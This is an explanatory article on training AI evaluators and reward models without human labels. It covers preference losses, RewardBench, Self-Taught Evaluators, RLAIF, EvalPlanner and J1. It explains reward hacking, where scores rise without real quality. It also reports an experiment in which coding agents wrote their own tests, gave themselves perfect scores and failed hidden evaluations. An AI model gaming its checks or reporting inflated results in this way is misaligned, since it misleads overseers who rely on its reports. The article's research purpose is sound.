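# Training AI evaluators without human labels, and whether this removes the need for trusted verification

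## Evaluators, preference labels and the verifier bottleneck

An evaluator is a model that scores or compares the outputs of other models. Developers of large language models use evaluators both during and after training. During training, the model being trained, called the policy, writes answers. The evaluator gives each answer a score, which serves as the reward, and an update makes high-scoring answers more likely. After training, an evaluator can replace the people who would compare two models' answers and judge which model did better. Errors do more damage during training because they push the policy toward whatever the evaluator overrates, while errors after training only make the measurement wrong. Researchers call it reward hacking when the score rises but the quality of the answers does not.

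Evaluators usually learn from human preference labels, which people make by reading two answers to a prompt and marking the better one. These labels are expensive, especially for tasks where only experts can tell a good answer from a bad one. Wang, Kulikov and colleagues (2024) point out in *Self-Taught Evaluators* that the labels also go out of date, because they describe the answers of older, weaker models. Several groups have therefore trained evaluators on labels that came from models or from the way the data was built. Whether this removes the need for a trusted check or only moves it to another part of the process is disputed.

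### From preference pairs to scores

A preference pair is two answers to the same prompt, with one marked as better. The standard way to use such pairs is reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced InstructGPT, describes three steps: fine-tuning a model on example answers, training a reward model on human preferences, and training the fine-tuned model by reinforcement learning against that reward model.

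A reward model gives a single answer a number. The people who labelled the data never gave numbers, only orderings, so training has to get from one to the other. The usual bridge is the Bradley–Terry model, a piece of statistics from 1952, which assumes that the chance of one answer beating another depends only on the difference between their scores. For each pair, training lowers the loss

−log σ(r(better) − r(worse))

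where r is the score and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any difference into a probability. Suppose the reward model gives the better answer 2.0 and the worse one 1.0. The difference is 1, σ(1) is about 0.73, and the loss is about 0.31. If training widens the difference to 3, the loss falls to about 0.05. Now suppose someone had marked the pair the wrong way round. The same two scores then give a loss of about 1.31, and training pushes them towards the wrong order.

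The formula doesn't depend on who ordered the pair, or whether anyone did. Researchers can use a constructed pair, in which they assume the order from how the two answers were produced, for example by assuming that a strong model's answer is better than a weak model's. The loss works the same way whether or not the assumption is correct.

Two other training methods come up often in this literature. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced DPO, which trains the policy directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), in which the policy generates several answers to the same prompt. Training then makes answers with rewards above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely, with a stronger effect the further the reward is from the average.

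A judge is a language model that gives a verdict on answers, usually after written reasoning. A capable model can do this from a prompt alone. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, found that GPT-4 agreed with human preferences over 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. But when the researchers swapped the order of two similar answers, GPT-4 gave the same verdict in only 65% of cases. On ten maths questions, each tried in both orders, it accepted a wrong answer 14 times out of 20, compared with 3 times out of 20 when the prompt included a reference solution. The answers it was shown misled it into wrongly grading an elementary problem that it could solve when asked separately. The models are old and the sample is tiny, but these results are a reason not to assume that a model can grade whatever it can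 solve.

### RewardBench and what a score of 88 means

Showing that an evaluator trained without human labels is as good as one trained with them requires testing both. For some time the most widely used test was RewardBench, which Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024) presented in *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling*. It has just under 3,000 prompts in four categories, and each prompt comes with a better and a worse answer.

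| Category | Pairs | Better answer | Worse answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 358 | From a stronger model, or with a high rating | From a weaker model, or with a low rating |
| Chat Hard | 456 | Follows the instruction | Often a fluent answer to a slightly different instruction |
| Safety | 740 | Refuses a dangerous request, or helps with a harmless one that sounds dangerous | Does the reverse |
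| Reasoning | 1,431 | Correct code or a reference maths solution | Code with a bug, or a wrong solution |

An evaluator earns a point when it ranks the better answer higher, so guessing scores 50%. In code, the label depends on which answer contains the bug, and in maths it depends on the reference solution. For some of the Chat pairs, the researchers started with answers that GPT-4 had rated very differently, then read them by hand. They discarded about 10% of these pairs, partly because of factual errors that the ratings had missed. Labels constructed without reading the pairs may therefore contain similar errors.

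Lambert and colleagues chose pairs whose ranking had a checkable reason, because ordinary human preferences would have been a poor measure. They note that accuracy on the older test sets tops out between 60 and 70% because the annotators disagree among themselves.

A score of 88 means the evaluator picks the better answer in 88% of pairs, averaged over categories. The 358 Chat pairs can therefore count as much as the 1,431 Reasoning pairs. An evaluator that scores 97, 84, 92 and 79 in the four categories also gets 88, even though it misses about one Reasoning pair in five. An evaluator can also rank every pair correctly and still accept bad answers when it sees them one at a time, so the score is a poor measure of absolute quality.

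A benchmark score is an even weaker guide to how well an evaluator will work as a reward. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built *RewardBench 2*, a harder successor to RewardBench in which one answer out of four is right, and leading models scored about 20 points lower on it. When they trained policies against different reward models, the reward model with the highest benchmark score did not always produce the best policy. The policies were markedly worse when the reward model and the policy came from different model families.

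Claims to match human labels depend on tests like these, in which people checked the pairs, even if nobody labelled the training pairs.

### The self-improvement loop and its bottleneck

Evaluators matter most where models train on their own output. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri et al., 2026) defines self-improvement as a process in which a model keeps raising its own capabilities without continuous human supervision. The paper argues that this is desirable because expert data is scarce and human feedback may stop being informative once models reach the level of their supervisors. In the simplest loop, the policy answers prompts, an evaluator judges the answers, and an update shifts the policy towards the answers that were judged well. The loop then repeats with the stronger policy. In some versions, such as Self-Rewarding Language Models, one model both writes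 and judges the answers.

The verifier bottleneck is the limit on this loop set by how reliably good outputs can be told from bad ones. As an argument it runs:

1. The update learns nothing about an answer's quality except through the evaluator's verdict.
2. So wherever verdict and quality come apart, the update follows the verdict.
3. They come apart more as training goes on, because the policy starts to write answers unlike those the evaluator learned from.
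4. The evaluator's own verdicts cannot be relied on to reveal this.
5. Therefore the loop improves real quality only as far as the evaluator is reliable, and finding out how far that is takes a trusted signal: a check that does not depend on the evaluator, such as human labels, known answers, code execution or a proof checker.

The first two steps roughly describe how the training works, and the third has good support. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, cites earlier measurements in which true quality peaks and then falls as a policy optimises a learned score harder. *Self-Improvement in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) also treats reliable verification as a condition of effective self-improvement, and the build-up of bias over rounds as an unsolved problem.

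The fourth step is the most open to dispute. Checking is sometimes easier than writing, and a model can then improve its outputs by using its own judgments to select among them. The size of that improvement is called the generation–verification gap. *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents* (Guo, Cao and colleagues, 2026) gives a conditional version of the step. If a system must accept or reject a change to itself using only evidence it can see, its rate of false rejections plus its rate of false acceptances is at least 1 − d, where d measures how different the evidence looks for good changes and for harmful ones (0 for identical, 1 for fully separable). If d is 0.2, the two rates add up to at least 0.8. The bound is restrictive only when d is small, and Guo and colleagues acknowledge that self-made evidence can be informative.

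### Does synthetic data remove the bottleneck or move it?

Those who think synthetic data removes the bottleneck can accept most of the argument, because it requires a trusted signal but not necessarily a human one. If someone deliberately makes one answer in a pair worse, the correct ranking is known without human labels. This holds at any scale, and at any level of difficulty where the method still produces a worse answer. Human labels are a noisy standard anyway.

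Supporters of training evaluators without human labels also have experimental results. Wang and colleagues trained Llama-3-70B-Instruct as a judge without preference labels and report that its RewardBench score rose from 75.4 to 88.3. (The 75.4 also counts some older test sets at half weight; on the four categories alone, the starting score is about 76.) The same seed model reached 85.6 when trained as a judge on human-labelled data, and a reward model trained on that data reached 88.8. More recently, *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (2026) describes a trained verifier, an evaluator that judges whether an answer is correct. It made iterative revision 14 times better on hard reasoning tasks and improved the policy 30% beyond the point where ordinary training on checkable answers plateaued. The verifier runs without reference solutions but learned from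 them in training, and those who think trusted verification is still needed emphasise this kind of dependence.

On that other view, the trusted check has moved. Chen and colleagues argue that every self-improvement loop rests on the claim that some signal can stand in for human judgment, and that the quality of this signal limits how far the loop can go. They rank formal proof checkers highest, followed by code execution, learned judges, and a model's own confidence. Across their survey, higher-ranked signals go with stronger self-improvement, though they describe this pattern as qualitative, not as a measured law.

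Guo and colleagues had language-model agents write programs to play Atari games over ten rounds, and each agent also wrote the tests for its own program. GPT-5.5 ended with a perfect self-score on all five games. On hidden evaluations, its programs lost every point at Pong, scored zero at Seaquest and got 7.4 at Breakout, where a human reference score is 30.5. When the researchers added a hidden audit that only accepted or rejected each change, GPT-5.5's Breakout score rose to 15.2. Scores varied a lot between the three runs, and for one model, MiniMax-M2.7, a gate based on the agent's own tests did almost as well as the audit (12.8 against 13.5). Self-written tests are not trained evaluators, so this is evidence by analogy. The audit was a program with no human judge, which fits the view that having an outside check matters more than having a person do the checking.

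Much of the disagreement is about how much outside checking is enough. Chen and colleagues conclude that fully closed loops degrade, that no practical system has to use one, and that nobody has established how little outside grounding suffices. People wrote the text that language models learn from, so a sceptic can find human input behind any result. A fairer test is whether that input carries information about which answers are better, and whether the result would hold without it.

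### Where human input can remain

Once the preference labels are gone, there are five places to look.

1. The prompts. People may have written them, or picked which kinds to keep. A prompt does not say which answer is right, but the selection decides what the evaluator learns to judge.
2. The seed model, from which the evaluator's training starts. If it has already been through training on human feedback, it holds human preferences before the first synthetic pair arrives.
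3. Written criteria, such as a rubric, a list of principles or the wording of the judging prompt.
4. The choice of settings and checkpoints. Someone decides which recipe to use and which training round to keep. If they decide by accuracy on labelled data, the labels have come back in.
5. The final test, where trusted labels decide whether the evaluator is any good.

The first three match the survey of self-trained evaluators in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026), which found that many keep human-written prompts, a supervised starting point or a judging format that people designed. The fourth is the easiest to miss because papers tend to report it in a line about hyperparameters. Reference answers used during training belong in a separate column because they are trusted signals in the training loop itself.

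### Early history: AI feedback in 2022 and 2023

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), from Anthropic, popularised replacing human labels with a model's verdicts. The researchers wanted to train a harmless assistant without human labels for harm. First, a model answered provocative prompts, criticised its answers against a written principle and revised them. The researchers fine-tuned a model on the revisions. The fine-tuned model then wrote pairs of answers, and a model picked the better answer in each pair according to a principle. The researchers trained a reward model on those choices and used it to train the policy. Crowdworkers rated the resulting assistant at least as harmless as ones trained on human harm labels.

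Human input remained in five places. Crowdworkers had written many of the prompts while trying to bait earlier models. The starting model had learned helpfulness from human feedback, and the reward model was also trained on human helpfulness labels. Bai and colleagues chose the roughly ten principles that replaced the harm labels, in what they describe as a fairly ad hoc and iterative way. Crowdworkers also did the final comparison.

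*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) supplied the missing direct comparison between reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) and from human feedback (RLHF). For RLAIF, Google's PaLM 2 labeled the preference pairs instead of people, seeing each pair in both orders to cancel position bias. Human raters preferred the RLAIF policy's summaries to those of a baseline without reinforcement learning 71% of the time, against 73% for the RLHF policy. When raters compared the two policies' summaries with each other, they preferred each equally often. RLAIF did better on harmlessness, with 88% of answers rated harmless against 76% for RLHF. By the paper's estimate, AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human labels.

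Lee and colleagues also relied on human labels when they tried several labelling prompts and used the one whose verdicts agreed best with human preferences, which is the fourth place on the list. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the method as replacing the probability that a person prefers an answer with the probability that a model does, and notes that any bias in the model can distort what the policy learns. In one experiment on helpful dialogue, the model that gave the rewards was the same checkpoint as the initial policy. Human raters still preferred the trained policy to the baseline 66% of the time.

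## Self-Taught Evaluators: a judge trained on answers made worse by construction

In 2024, Wang and colleagues at Meta introduced Self-Taught Evaluators, a method for training a judge on pairs of answers that nobody had compared. For each prompt, a language model wrote one ordinary answer and one answer to a slightly different prompt. The researchers assumed that the ordinary answer was the better response to the original prompt. They then trained the seed model, Llama-3-70B-Instruct, on written judgments that agreed with that assumption.

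### One prompt through every step

Take an invented prompt: "My train leaves at 14:40 and the journey takes 2 hours 35 minutes. When do I arrive?"

1. Choosing prompts. The researchers started with WildChat, a collection of conversations between real users and ChatGPT. A second model, Mixtral 8x22B Instruct, sorted the prompts into categories such as coding, creative writing and reasoning. The researchers kept 20,582 reasoning prompts because they expected these to be hard. The train question would be one of them.
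2. Writing the better answer. Mixtral answers the prompt in the normal way and gets 17:15.
3. Writing the worse answer. The researchers show Mixtral the prompt and its first answer, and ask for a modified prompt that is "highly relevant but not semantically identical", followed by a good answer to the modified prompt. Mixtral might write "My train arrives at 14:40 after a journey of 2 hours 35 minutes. When did I leave?" and answer 12:05, with correct working. The pair keeps only the original prompt and the two answers, in random order.
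4. Judging. The current judge reads the prompt and both answers and writes 15 separate judgments, each with some reasoning and a verdict. Suppose 11 of them pick 17:15 and four pick 12:05.
5. Filtering. The researchers throw out the four judgments that disagree with the constructed order and keep one of the other 11 at random. If all 15 had picked 12:05, they would have dropped the pair. They also balance the data so that "A is better" and "B is better" come up equally often.
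6. Fine-tuning. Llama-3-70B-Instruct learns to write the kept judgment when it sees the prompt and the two answers.
7. Repeating. The new judge writes the next round of judgments, and fine-tuning starts again from the original Llama-3-70B-Instruct.

Mixtral writes the first round's judgments because no trained judge exists yet. Each round restarts from the seed model, so weights do not carry over from the previous round, although mistakes still can through the judgments. Wang and colleagues expect the training set to grow as the judge improves, because a better judge reaches the intended verdict on more pairs.

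How each pair is constructed determines which answer counts as better, and a model writes the reasoning. Because a model wrote every kept judgment unaided, fine-tuning mostly makes the judge do reliably what it, or Mixtral, already did some of the time. The method therefore needs a seed model that can already judge reasonably well.

### What the filter lets through

The filter is lenient. If the judge gives the intended verdict with probability p on each try, it gives it at least once in 15 tries with probability 1 − (1 − p)^15. That is more than 99.99% when p is 0.5, and still 79% when p is only 0.1. The researchers discard a pair only when the judge almost always decides against the intended order.

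That is useful when a pair is hard and the intended order is right, because the judge can learn from a rare success, but it does harm when the intended order is wrong, because the judge then learns from a rare mistake. The filter also checks only the verdict, so a judgment in favor of 17:15 passes whether the reason given is that the answer is "clearer" or that the other answer addresses the wrong question.

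Wang and colleagues print a training example in which the construction seems to have failed to make one answer worse. The prompt asks for the "difference in percentage between 16200 and 12000". Both answers use the same formula and steps to reach 35%, but one calls the result a percentage difference and the other a percentage increase. The judgment gives both full marks for accuracy, relevance, clarity and use of the formula, then picks the first for its more specific term. Arguably "percentage increase" is the more exact name. Because the judge can't declare a tie, this example teaches it to justify a preference that has no basis.

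Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2023) had already used almost the same construction to build the LLMBar test, described in *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following*. They checked every pair by hand, partly because an answer to a prompt too close to the original may also be correct for the original. Wang and colleagues relied on the filter instead, which, going by the arithmetic above, would remove only some of the pairs with this problem.

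### The comparison with human labels

For human labels, the Meta team used NVIDIA's *HelpSteer2* dataset (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024). About 1,000 annotators rated answers for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, with at least three annotators per answer (3.41 on average). The researchers and their contractor discarded about half the annotations, largely because annotators disagreed. They also removed prompts containing code, since the annotators lacked the expertise to rate the answers. This left 10,681 pairs of answers.

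Wang and colleagues at Meta combined the five ratings into one score, took the higher-scoring answer as the better one, and ran their training loop on these pairs from the same seed. The table gives the RewardBench results for both judges and for a classifier that the NVIDIA team trained on HelpSteer2. The classifier outputs ratings without written reasoning.

| Evaluator | Overall | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
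|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed model | 75.4 | 97.6 | 58.9 | 69.2 | 78.5 |
| Constructed pairs, round 1 | 83.9 | 98.3 | 69.0 | 85.7 | 82.6 |
| Constructed pairs, round 2 | 86.0 | 97.5 | 75.4 | 89.5 | 81.7 |
| Constructed pairs, round 3 | 87.5 | 97.2 | 79.1 | 89.7 | 83.9 |
| Constructed pairs, round 4 | 87.7 | 98.0 | 80.3 | 90.5 | 82.2 |
| Constructed pairs, round 5 | 88.3 | 96.6 | 84.2 | 91.5 | 81.0 |
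| The same, majority of 32 votes | 88.7 | 96.9 | 84.0 | 91.5 | 82.5 |
| Human labels, round 1 | 85.6 | 96.9 | 70.0 | 88.8 | 86.7 |
| Human labels, round 2 | 86.3 | 96.1 | 72.4 | 91.1 | 85.7 |
| Human labels, round 3 | 87.0 | 95.0 | 74.2 | 91.2 | 87.8 |
| Human labels, round 4 | 87.0 | 94.1 | 77.2 | 91.6 | 85.1 |
| Human labels, classifier | 88.8 | 91.3 | 80.3 | 92.8 | 90.7 |

These results are from 2024, and later judges have scored higher. At the time, 88.3 was above GPT-4 (84.3) and about level with Gemini 1.5 Pro (88.1).

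Wang and colleagues first compare a score of 88.3, after five rounds of training on constructed pairs, with 85.6, after one round on human labels. After one round each, the judge trained on human labels scores 1.7 points higher. By the fourth round, the judge trained on constructed pairs is ahead, 87.7 to 87.0. So training on constructed pairs improved more with repeated rounds, and the two kinds of data ended up about equally good for training this kind of judge.

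Differences of less than a point mean little here. Wang and colleagues give the first-round score as 83.5, 83.8 and 83.9 in different places. They attribute the 88.7 to the third-round judge in the text but to the fifth-round judge in the table. When they shuffled the order of the answers in five different ways, the final judge's score ranged from 88.3 to 88.9. It scored 85.5 when the better answer always came first and 91.1 when the better answer always came second, so it favoured the second answer even though the training data was balanced. The reported 88.3 is the average of those two scores.

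The classifier's score of 88.8 is also close, but the classifier differs from the judge in more than its labels. Wang, Dong and colleagues started from the base version of Llama 3 70B, before instruction tuning, and trained it to predict the ratings themselves, which carry more information than a ranking of two answers. Training a 340-billion-parameter base model on the same 10,681 pairs gave a score of 92.0.

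A newer seed model would also have helped. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, the next version of the same model, scored 82.2 with prompting alone. This gain over the older version's prompted score was about half of what the older version gained from five rounds of training. The newer model also scored 85.2 on Reasoning, higher than the trained judge in any round.

### Where the points came from

Nearly all of the improvement from the seed to round five came from Chat Hard, which rose by 25.3 points, and Safety, which rose by 22.3. Reasoning rose by 2.5 and Chat fell by 1.0.

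The small gain on Reasoning seems odd at first, since the researchers had picked reasoning prompts for training. The score was also lower after round five (81.0) than after round one (82.6), while the judge trained on human labels scored 86.7 after a single round. One likely explanation is that the mistakes in the training pairs differ in kind from those in the test. Lambert and colleagues note that the two answers in RewardBench's code pairs often differ by only one or two tokens. The wrong maths solutions in the test are real mistakes by a model. To rank those pairs, a judge has to find the error in the working. In a constructed pair, the worse answer may have no error in its working. For example, the judge can rank the two answers about the train by noticing that one gives a departure time, without checking any arithmetic.

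The answers in HelpSteer2 are mostly real attempts by different models at the same prompt, so the worse ones contain the mistakes that models actually make. The judge trained on them did better on Reasoning even though its training prompts contained no code. This fits the explanation, but the two datasets also differ in their prompts and in the models that wrote the answers.

Chat Hard is much closer to the training data. Of its 456 pairs, 226 come from two parts of LLMBar in which the worse answer is an answer to a similar prompt. Zeng and colleagues found the similar prompt in the same dataset for 134 of them and had GPT-4 write it for the other 92. They then kept the pairs that fooled most of their ChatGPT-based judges. In Lambert and colleagues' results, the seed got 32.5% of the 134 pairs right and 57.6% of the 92, compared with 81.1% and 83.0% in the two Chat Hard subsets that come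 from ordinary comparisons.

These figures imply that at least about half of the improvement came from pairs built in the same way as the judge's training data. A rise from 58.9 to 84.2 means about 115 more correct pairs, but the seed had got only about 58 pairs wrong outside the two similar-prompt groups. Even if the trained judge corrected all of those, the other 57 or so must come from the similar-prompt groups.

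The gain still has some value, because an answer to the wrong question is a bad answer, and the seed model was poor at detecting one. But the construction alone doesn't explain the gain. When Wang and colleagues built pairs in the same way from coding prompts, the Chat Hard score fell slightly, to 55.9. So the kind of prompt also matters, though the experiments don't show why.

The safety score improved with every data source the researchers tried, including maths problems (79.4) and coding prompts (85.3), which have little to do with when a model should refuse a request. Perhaps the seed model already had the relevant knowledge from its own safety training, and practice at comparing answers made that knowledge easier to use.

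### Agreement with people

Wang and colleagues also tested the judge on two sets of human verdicts, the first being MT-Bench, where people had compared chatbots' answers. Leaving out ties, the seed model agreed with people on 77.8% of comparisons. Agreement after each of the five training rounds was 79.0, 78.7, 78.9, 77.5 and 78.9%. Voting raised the last figure to 79.5%, compared with 79.1% for GPT-4. The judge therefore improved by about one point on MT-Bench, compared with about 12 points on RewardBench.

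There may not have been much more to gain, since Zheng and colleagues had found that people agree with each other on roughly 80% of such comparisons. The average also combines gains in some categories with losses in others. Agreement on coding questions rose from 73.8% to 81.8%, which suggests that the judge learned more than how to match answers to prompts. Agreement fell from 78.8% to 75.2% on roleplay and from 70% to 68.5% on writing. The coding figure moved by several points between rounds, though, so no single category is strong evidence.

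The second set was the validation part of HelpSteer2, about 530 pairs of mostly model-written answers with careful human ratings. Average accuracy rose from 65.5% to 71.0%, with a high of 71.4% in round four. The share of pairs where the judge picked the right answer with the answers shown in either order rose from 56.5% to 60.6%, so the final judge was still wrong in at least one order for about two pairs in five. These results are probably the paper's best evidence that the training carries over to ordinary answers, because nobody had made these answers worse on purpose.

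All of these tests measure agreement with fixed labels. Wang and colleagues did not train a policy against the judge, and they tested it only on pairs of answers. The results don't show how accurate the judge would remain once a policy started to exploit its mistakes.

### Changes to the recipe

The choice of prompts made a large difference. After one round of training, a judge trained on pairs from WildChat's reasoning prompts scored 83.5 overall, while one trained on pairs from its coding prompts scored 79.4. Two other sources needed trusted labels. Training on pairs about harmlessness, ranked by people, gave 79.6, and training on pairs from GSM8K, a set of school maths problems with known answers, gave 79.3. The researchers built the GSM8K pairs by sampling several solutions from a model and matching a right one with a wrong one, so the wrong solutions were natural mistakes. GSM8K produced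 the best Reasoning score of the four sources, 83.0, although its overall score was the lowest.

The judge also scored lower, at 80.7 instead of 83.8, when the researchers asked a model for a bad answer to the original prompt rather than altering the prompt. An earlier finding by Zeng and colleagues may explain this. When they asked GPT-4 for answers that looked good but were wrong or unhelpful, most of what it wrote was either correct or obviously wrong. Correct answers make the pair's label false, and the judge learns little from obviously wrong ones. Altering the prompt avoids this problem because the model only has to write a good answer, which is what it does best.

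Adding human labels helped little. Wang and colleagues mixed constructed and human-labelled pairs in five proportions and got scores from 83.3 to 85.8, against 85.6 for human labels alone. The scores followed no clear pattern, and one part human labels to five parts constructed did as well as two parts to one. In another experiment, they first trained the seed model on HelpSteer2, then used it to write the judgments. The resulting judge scored 87.0 after one round, compared with 83.9 without HelpSteer2, but slipped to 86.6 after two. Human labels seem to have saved a couple of rounds without raising the final score.

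The judge was also not fully self-taught in its first round, because Mixtral wrote both the answers and the judgments used to train it. The method still worked when Llama-3-70B-Instruct did both jobs, but the first-round score was 81.4 instead of 83.9. When Llama judged Mixtral's answers, the score was 80.0.

### Do planted errors resemble natural ones?

Deliberately adding a fault to one answer in a pair shows which answer is better without human labels, but it also limits what a judge can learn from the data. The judge might learn to spot planted faults without getting much better at finding the ones that models make by accident.

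Planted faults seem to have a recognisable style. Zeng and colleagues noticed that the altered prompts GPT-4 wrote for LLMBar followed consistent patterns, often replacing a phrase with a related one, and were less varied than similar prompts from existing datasets. *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026) deals with a version of this problem in reward models that score each step of a solution. Its training set has 20,000 planted errors, and the researchers adjusted the mix because their templates produced some kinds of error far more often than others.

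Variety may not be enough, however. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) inserted mistakes into worked solutions and trained small models to announce and correct each one. They based these mistakes on ones that models really made. On four-digit multiplication, 99% of the natural errors made by the model gemma-3 exactly matched one of 10,000 planted errors. Yet after training, gemma-3 recognised 83% of planted errors and only 20% of natural ones. On small Sudoku puzzles, Qwen2.5 recognised 94% of planted errors and 8% of natural ones. The smallest gap was Qwen2.5's on multiplication, where it recognised 100% of planted errors and 78% of natural ones.

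Wu and colleagues think context explains the difference. A model makes a natural mistake where the preceding text misleads it, and the same text may stop it from noticing the mistake, whereas a planted mistake can appear anywhere. If they are right, the problem should be worst when a judge shares the blind spots of the model it judges. But the models tested had only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and were checking a solution halfway through. A 70-billion-parameter judge comparing two finished answers has more information, so the drop would probably be a different size.

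Planted errors worked better in an earlier project at OpenAI. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) paid programmers to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written. They then trained a model called CriticGPT, mostly on code with inserted bugs, to write critiques that point out errors. On code with natural errors, people still preferred the model's critiques to human ones 63% of the time. Versions trained without inserted bugs did much worse on both kinds of error. McAleese and colleagues suspect that inserted bugs help because people agree more about which critique is better when they know what the bug is, which makes the labels more reliable.

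CriticGPT's planted errors took a lot of human work, though. The programmers were supposed to check that an existing critic missed each bug in at least one of three attempts, which made the bugs noticeably subtler. People also ranked the critiques. Even so, McAleese and colleagues list the difference between inserted and natural bugs as a key limitation. Meta's method had no such check on subtlety, and its filter had the opposite effect because it removed the pairs that the judge never got right.

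The Self-Taught Evaluator's results fall between these two cases. The judge improved by 25 points on Chat Hard, where half the pairs have the same kind of fault as its training data. It improved by one to six points on RewardBench's Reasoning pairs, MT-Bench and the HelpSteer2 validation set, where most of the faults are of other kinds. Noise in the human verdicts limits the measured gains on MT-Bench and HelpSteer2, so some of the gap would exist even if the skill transferred perfectly. It still looks as if part of the skill transfers and a good deal doesn't.

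### The human input that remained

The main training run used no human preference labels or reference answers. Of the five places where human input can remain, the final test is the clearest case, because people had checked or supplied the labels in all three test sets. People also wrote the WildChat prompts, and the researchers chose to train on the reasoning prompts, which led to a score about four points higher than the coding prompts did.

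The written criteria also came from people. The judging prompt contains instructions to compare answers impartially on helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, and not to favour longer answers. MT-Bench and RewardBench use the same prompt, so the judge was trained on the exact instructions later used to test it.

Wang and colleagues chose between checkpoints using accuracy and position bias on held-out pairs. How they chose the recipe itself is less clear. The main experiment used the options that scored highest on RewardBench for the prompt source, the method of making the worse answer and the models. The researchers say they chose reasoning prompts because they expected them to be hard. If RewardBench scores also guided any of these choices, the benchmark's labels had some influence on the training.

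Most of the human judgment came in through the seed model. Llama-3-70B-Instruct had already been through instruction tuning and preference training, for which its developers reported using 10 million examples, according to Wang, Dong and colleagues. Mixtral, which wrote the answers and the first judgments, was also an instruction-tuned model. Self-Taught Evaluators lists as a limitation that the method needs a capable seed model that is "already reasonably aligned to human (or legal/policy) preferences". Its experiments included no smaller models and did not start from a base model without that training.

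## Later judges trained on constructed pairs, and their benchmark scores

The Self-Taught Evaluator barely improved on RewardBench's Reasoning pairs. In 2025, researchers at Meta trained two more judges, EvalPlanner and J1, on the same altered-prompt pairs and on pairs of solutions to maths problems, where only one solution reaches the known answer. Which response is better is only assumed in the altered-prompt pairs, but in the maths pairs it comes from an answer key, which is a trusted signal even though nobody compared the two solutions. Neither judge used preference labels, but about a fifth of their training pairs relied on a check from outside the model.

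### EvalPlanner: planning before judging

An essay and a maths solution need different checks, so a fixed list of criteria suits some tasks badly. In *Learning to Plan & Reason for Evaluation with Thinking-LLM-as-a-Judge*, Saha, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a judge that writes a plan for evaluating answers to the prompt, then follows it to reach a verdict. They trained one version from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and another from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, using 21,729 pairs. Of these, 17,588 came from the Self-Taught Evaluators project, and the other 4,141 were maths pairs built from Mixtral's solutions to problems in MATH, a dataset with reference answers.

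The judge then learns from its own attempts:

1. It reads only the prompt and writes five plans.
2. It carries out each plan eight times, four times with the answers in each order, which makes 40 verdicts per pair.
3. An attempt counts as correct if its verdict picks the intended answer. The researchers drop a pair if no attempt is correct.
4. The seed model learns to imitate correct attempts. Two rounds of DPO then make correct attempts more likely and incorrect ones less likely, with the updated judge writing the attempts for the second round.

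The Self-Taught Evaluator had learned only from correct judgments, whereas EvalPlanner also learns from the incorrect ones.

The two versions scored 93.9 and 93.8 on RewardBench, up from 84.0 and 85.4 for the seed models with prompting alone. Training on just the first 5,000 pairs gave 92.3. Using all the pairs in a single round of DPO gave 92.5, so the fresh attempts in the second round helped more than the extra pairs.

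In a smaller experiment, Saha and colleagues used only 2,500 maths prompts. Fine-tuning on correct attempts raised the score from 84.0 to 86.8, and DPO raised it to 90.5. Maths pairs alone therefore gave about two-thirds of the full improvement, even though most of the benchmark score does not involve maths. Maths pairs had been the worst of the four sources for the Self-Taught Evaluator, which suggests that the training method matters at least as much as the pairs.

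### J1: reinforcement learning on the same pairs

*J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reused EvalPlanner's data, about 17,000 altered-prompt pairs and 5,000 maths pairs, but replaced DPO with GRPO. The judge received a reward of 1 if its verdict matched the pair's ranking and 0 otherwise, regardless of its reasoning. The seed models were Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct.

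*Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (2026) cites a finding from JudgeLRM, another judge trained with GRPO, that fine-tuning on example judgments helps less in domains that demand more reasoning. That finding gave some reason to expect reinforcement learning to help. At 70 billion parameters, J1 scored about three points higher than EvalPlanner on two harder tests of correctness, although its RewardBench score of 93.3 was slightly lower.

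Whitehouse and colleagues also tried to stop the judge from favouring an answer because of its position. They put both orders of each pair in the same training batch, and in one variant rewarded the judge only if it was right in both orders. As a more thorough fix, they trained a judge that sees one answer at a time and scores it from 0 to 10. They used the same pairs and rewarded this judge when it gave the better answer the higher score. On JudgeBench, a test of difficult pairs, the 8B version ranked 57.7% of pairs correctly, while the 8B judge that sees both answers together was right in both orders on 42.0%. At 70B the two designs tied at 60.0%.

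Saha and colleagues chose their final checkpoints using held-out constructed pairs, while Whitehouse and colleagues chose the final J1 models by their accuracy on RewardBench. The benchmark's labels therefore had some influence on J1, so J1's RewardBench score is weaker evidence than its scores on other benchmarks.

Meta has since used a judge of this kind to provide rewards. Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improving Training & Thinking*, had Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct spoil passages of ordinary text, then used GRPO to train an 8B judge on 75,432 examples to tell the original from the spoiled version. The judge scored continuations written by a small model during pretraining. Judges preferred the resulting model's text to that of a conventionally pretrained one in up to 86.3% of comparisons. The experiments also used a much larger prompted model as the judge, so that figure doesn't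 show how much the trained judge contributed.

### Judging answers about images

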